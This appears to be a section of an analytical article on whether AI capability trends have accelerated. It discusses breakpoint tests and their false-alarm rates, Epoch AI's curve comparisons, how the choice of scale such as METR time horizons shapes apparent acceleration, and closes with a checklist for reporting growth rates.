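### Testing a claim of acceleration

Ho and colleagues looked for acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, whose date they estimated from the data. The best fit put the breakpoint in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The second slope is 1.95 times the first, just below the threshold of 2 that they had set for declaring an acceleration.

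Ho and colleagues tested this detector on simulated data. When capability growth doubled and the noise was moderate, the detector usually detected the change within two to three months. But it also flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. They therefore recommend using the detector as a prompt for further investigation.

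A single alarm is weak evidence of a real acceleration. Suppose the detector catches 90% of real accelerations, and an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that one has occurred. Out of 100 such cases, the detector would give 18 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so the probability of a real acceleration after an alarm would be only 37%.

The method produces false alarms partly because it tries many break dates and keeps the one that fits best. Random scatter nearly always produces some date at which the slope seems to change. A fixed threshold for the slope ratio doesn't account for this search or for the uncertainty in each slope. A better test would simulate many series from a single straight line, with the same release dates, noise and selection of records as the real data, and search each one for a break. If fewer than 5% of the simulated series had a slope ratio as large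 as the observed one, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study instead compared how well eight curves predict new data. The curves included a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The study fitted each curve to the early part of each series, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process.

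On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's horizons on a log scale, and an index of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep as the non-reasoning line. On the fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, but that series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the separate lines, so Epoch AI concludes that progress has sped up but doesn't commit to a precise rate.

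Fitting separate lines can also distinguish a jump from a change in slope. In the September data, the reasoning line begins 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. If the two lines have to meet at the break, like those of Ho and colleagues, they can't represent such a jump, and part of it appears as faster growth.

The earlier rate in the September data depends heavily on GPT-4. It is the only record model from 2023 in that series, and the next one, Claude 3 Opus, came out almost a year later. Leaving out GPT-4 raises the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, which reduces the apparent acceleration from a factor of 2.2 to 1.3. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130.

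Deleting GPT-4 would be a mistake, because the long wait for a better model is evidence of slow progress in 2023. The April study also included an earlier point, GPT-3.5 from March 2022, although Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. But the steeper slope without GPT-4 and the April 2024 break both suggest that progress had already sped up before reasoning models appeared. The evidence that frontier scores have risen faster since early 2024 is therefore stronger than the evidence that reasoning models caused all of the change.

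### How acceleration depends on the scale

Whether a trend is straight or curved depends on the units. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion from their capability C to METR's time horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The table applies it to a model series that starts at GPT-4's capability and improves by exactly 0.55 units a year. The last column gives the expected scores on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.4 and a slope of 3.

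| Year | Capability | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 8% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 32% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 71% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 93% |

All three columns describe the same progress. Capability rises at a constant rate, the horizon gains 25 minutes in the first year and 24 hours in the third, and the benchmark score's growth speeds up and then slows down. When people say that METR's trend has accelerated, they usually mean that the doubling time has become shorter, which bends the trend line upward on a logarithmic scale. Even with a constant doubling time, the horizon in minutes grows exponentially.

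A sudden change of pace is less dependent on the scale than a gradual curve. If f converts capability to another scale, the growth rate on that scale is

f′(C) × (growth rate of C)

C is almost the same just before and just after a break, so f′(C) cancels out of the ratio of the two growth rates. A growth rate that doubles at a particular moment therefore doubles on any smooth scale. The ratio of the average rates over the years before and after the break does depend on the scale, because f′(C) changes as models improve.

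The argument fails if the scale exaggerates differences between models above a certain level of capability, which could happen if harder tests replace easier ones at that level. Steady progress would then appear to speed up when the frontier reached it. Models that lag behind the frontier would help distinguish this distortion from a real acceleration. If the scale is responsible, the lagging models should appear to speed up later, when they reach the same level, whereas if AI development sped up everywhere at once, they should speed up at about the same date as the frontier.

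Two indexes that accelerate together may also share this fault, especially if both rely on newer tests of coding and reasoning for their upper range. Their estimates of the acceleration also differ. Epoch AI found that the ECI's growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, while METR's horizons grew only 40% faster from October 2024. If the ECI were linearly related to the logarithm of the horizon, as the conversion assumes, both growth rates would have increased by the same ratio.

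### Whether capability has a natural unit

Some critics doubt that any scale can settle whether progress has accelerated. Benchmark scores can rank models, but any conversion that preserves the ranking fits that information equally well. To say that two improvements are the same size, an analyst needs a further assumption, such as the S-shaped curve in item response theory. On this view, whether capability has grown faster depends on what the analyst decides to count, as does whether the step from a fair to a good chess player is larger than the step from good to excellent.

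One response is to measure capability in a unit from outside the tests, such as task length. Task length has a true zero, and a doubling means the same thing everywhere on the scale. It is also directly relevant to anyone who wants to know how much work they can hand to an AI system.

A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* objects that measuring ability in minutes can exaggerate the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%, yet Opus 4.5's time horizon was roughly twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. If one software engineer solved 75% of the tasks and another 65%, few people would call the first three times as good. In the same discussion, a METR employee, speaking personally, explains the exponential trend. The lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each additional percentage point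 of tasks solved multiplies the horizon by a similar factor, and the share that models solve has risen at a roughly constant rate.

The trend is still real under this explanation. Models can complete much longer tasks than before, and the employee found that the trend stays exponential when other curves replace METR's logistic one. But the explanation does mean that task length can grow exponentially while the skill behind it grows steadily.

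Economic value is another possible unit, and it doesn't depend on any benchmark. If an AI system does work that would have cost an employer $1,000 instead of $500, its output is worth twice as much. But wages and prices also change with competition and demand, and a system that completes a one-day test task may still be unable to do a day's work in a real job. Revenue from AI could grow quickly for years as more companies started using it, even if capability didn't improve.

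A third option, which Epoch AI offers for the ECI, is to translate a capability score into expected scores on familiar benchmarks. This makes the score easier to understand, but it can't show whether progress has accelerated, because percentages have no natural unit either.

An analyst should choose the external unit to suit the decision the trend is meant to inform. Someone planning how much work to delegate can use task length, and someone forecasting spending can use money. For a general claim that AI progress has sped up, the analyst should show the result in at least two units. If the acceleration appears in only one, the analyst should limit the claim to that unit.

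### What to report

A reader can judge a growth rate only if its author has stated how the series was assembled. Costa suggests checking whether the author has defined what the trend measures, whether enough models have data on both axes, whether different benchmark versions are linked, whether the protocol is recorded, and whether the uncertainty estimate accounts for results that come from the same source.

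The number of results is a poor guide to how much independent evidence there is. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's collection, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Accounting for how unevenly the results were spread across sources, the collection had the equivalent of fewer than two equally represented sources. A fault in METR's tasks would therefore affect most of the collection.

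The following checklist covers these questions and the choices described above:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Versions | The version and date of every benchmark, and the edition of any index |
| Models counted | The selection rule, the first and last release dates, and how many models were tested in each period |
| Bridge models | Their names, developers and scores on both tests |
| Link | The scale, the formula, the slope with its interval, and the result without each bridge model or generation |
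| Anchors | Which benchmarks have fixed properties, how the author checked them for drift, and the rate without any suspect ones |
| Protocol | Agent software, token budget, number of attempts and grader, with the date of every change |
| Treatment of error | Any correction applied, which errors the interval includes, and how many independent sources supplied the data |
| Unit | The unit of growth, and whether a claim of acceleration holds in another one |
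| Alternatives | The growth rate under each reasonable choice of models, link, scoring rule, curve and starting date |

The last item should be a set of numbers, because a list of caveats doesn't show how much each choice matters. For METR's horizons before the March 2026 correction, it could look like this:

| Calculation | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Models since 2023, old suite | 165 days |
| The same trend, converted with Costa's link | 137 days (119 to 162 from the link alone) |
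| Models since 2023, new suite | 131 days |
| Models since 2024, new suite | 89 days |

Moving the starting date from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by 42 days, more than changing the suite does. Publishing only the 89-day estimate, even with a carefully calculated interval, would leave out the choice that affects the result most.
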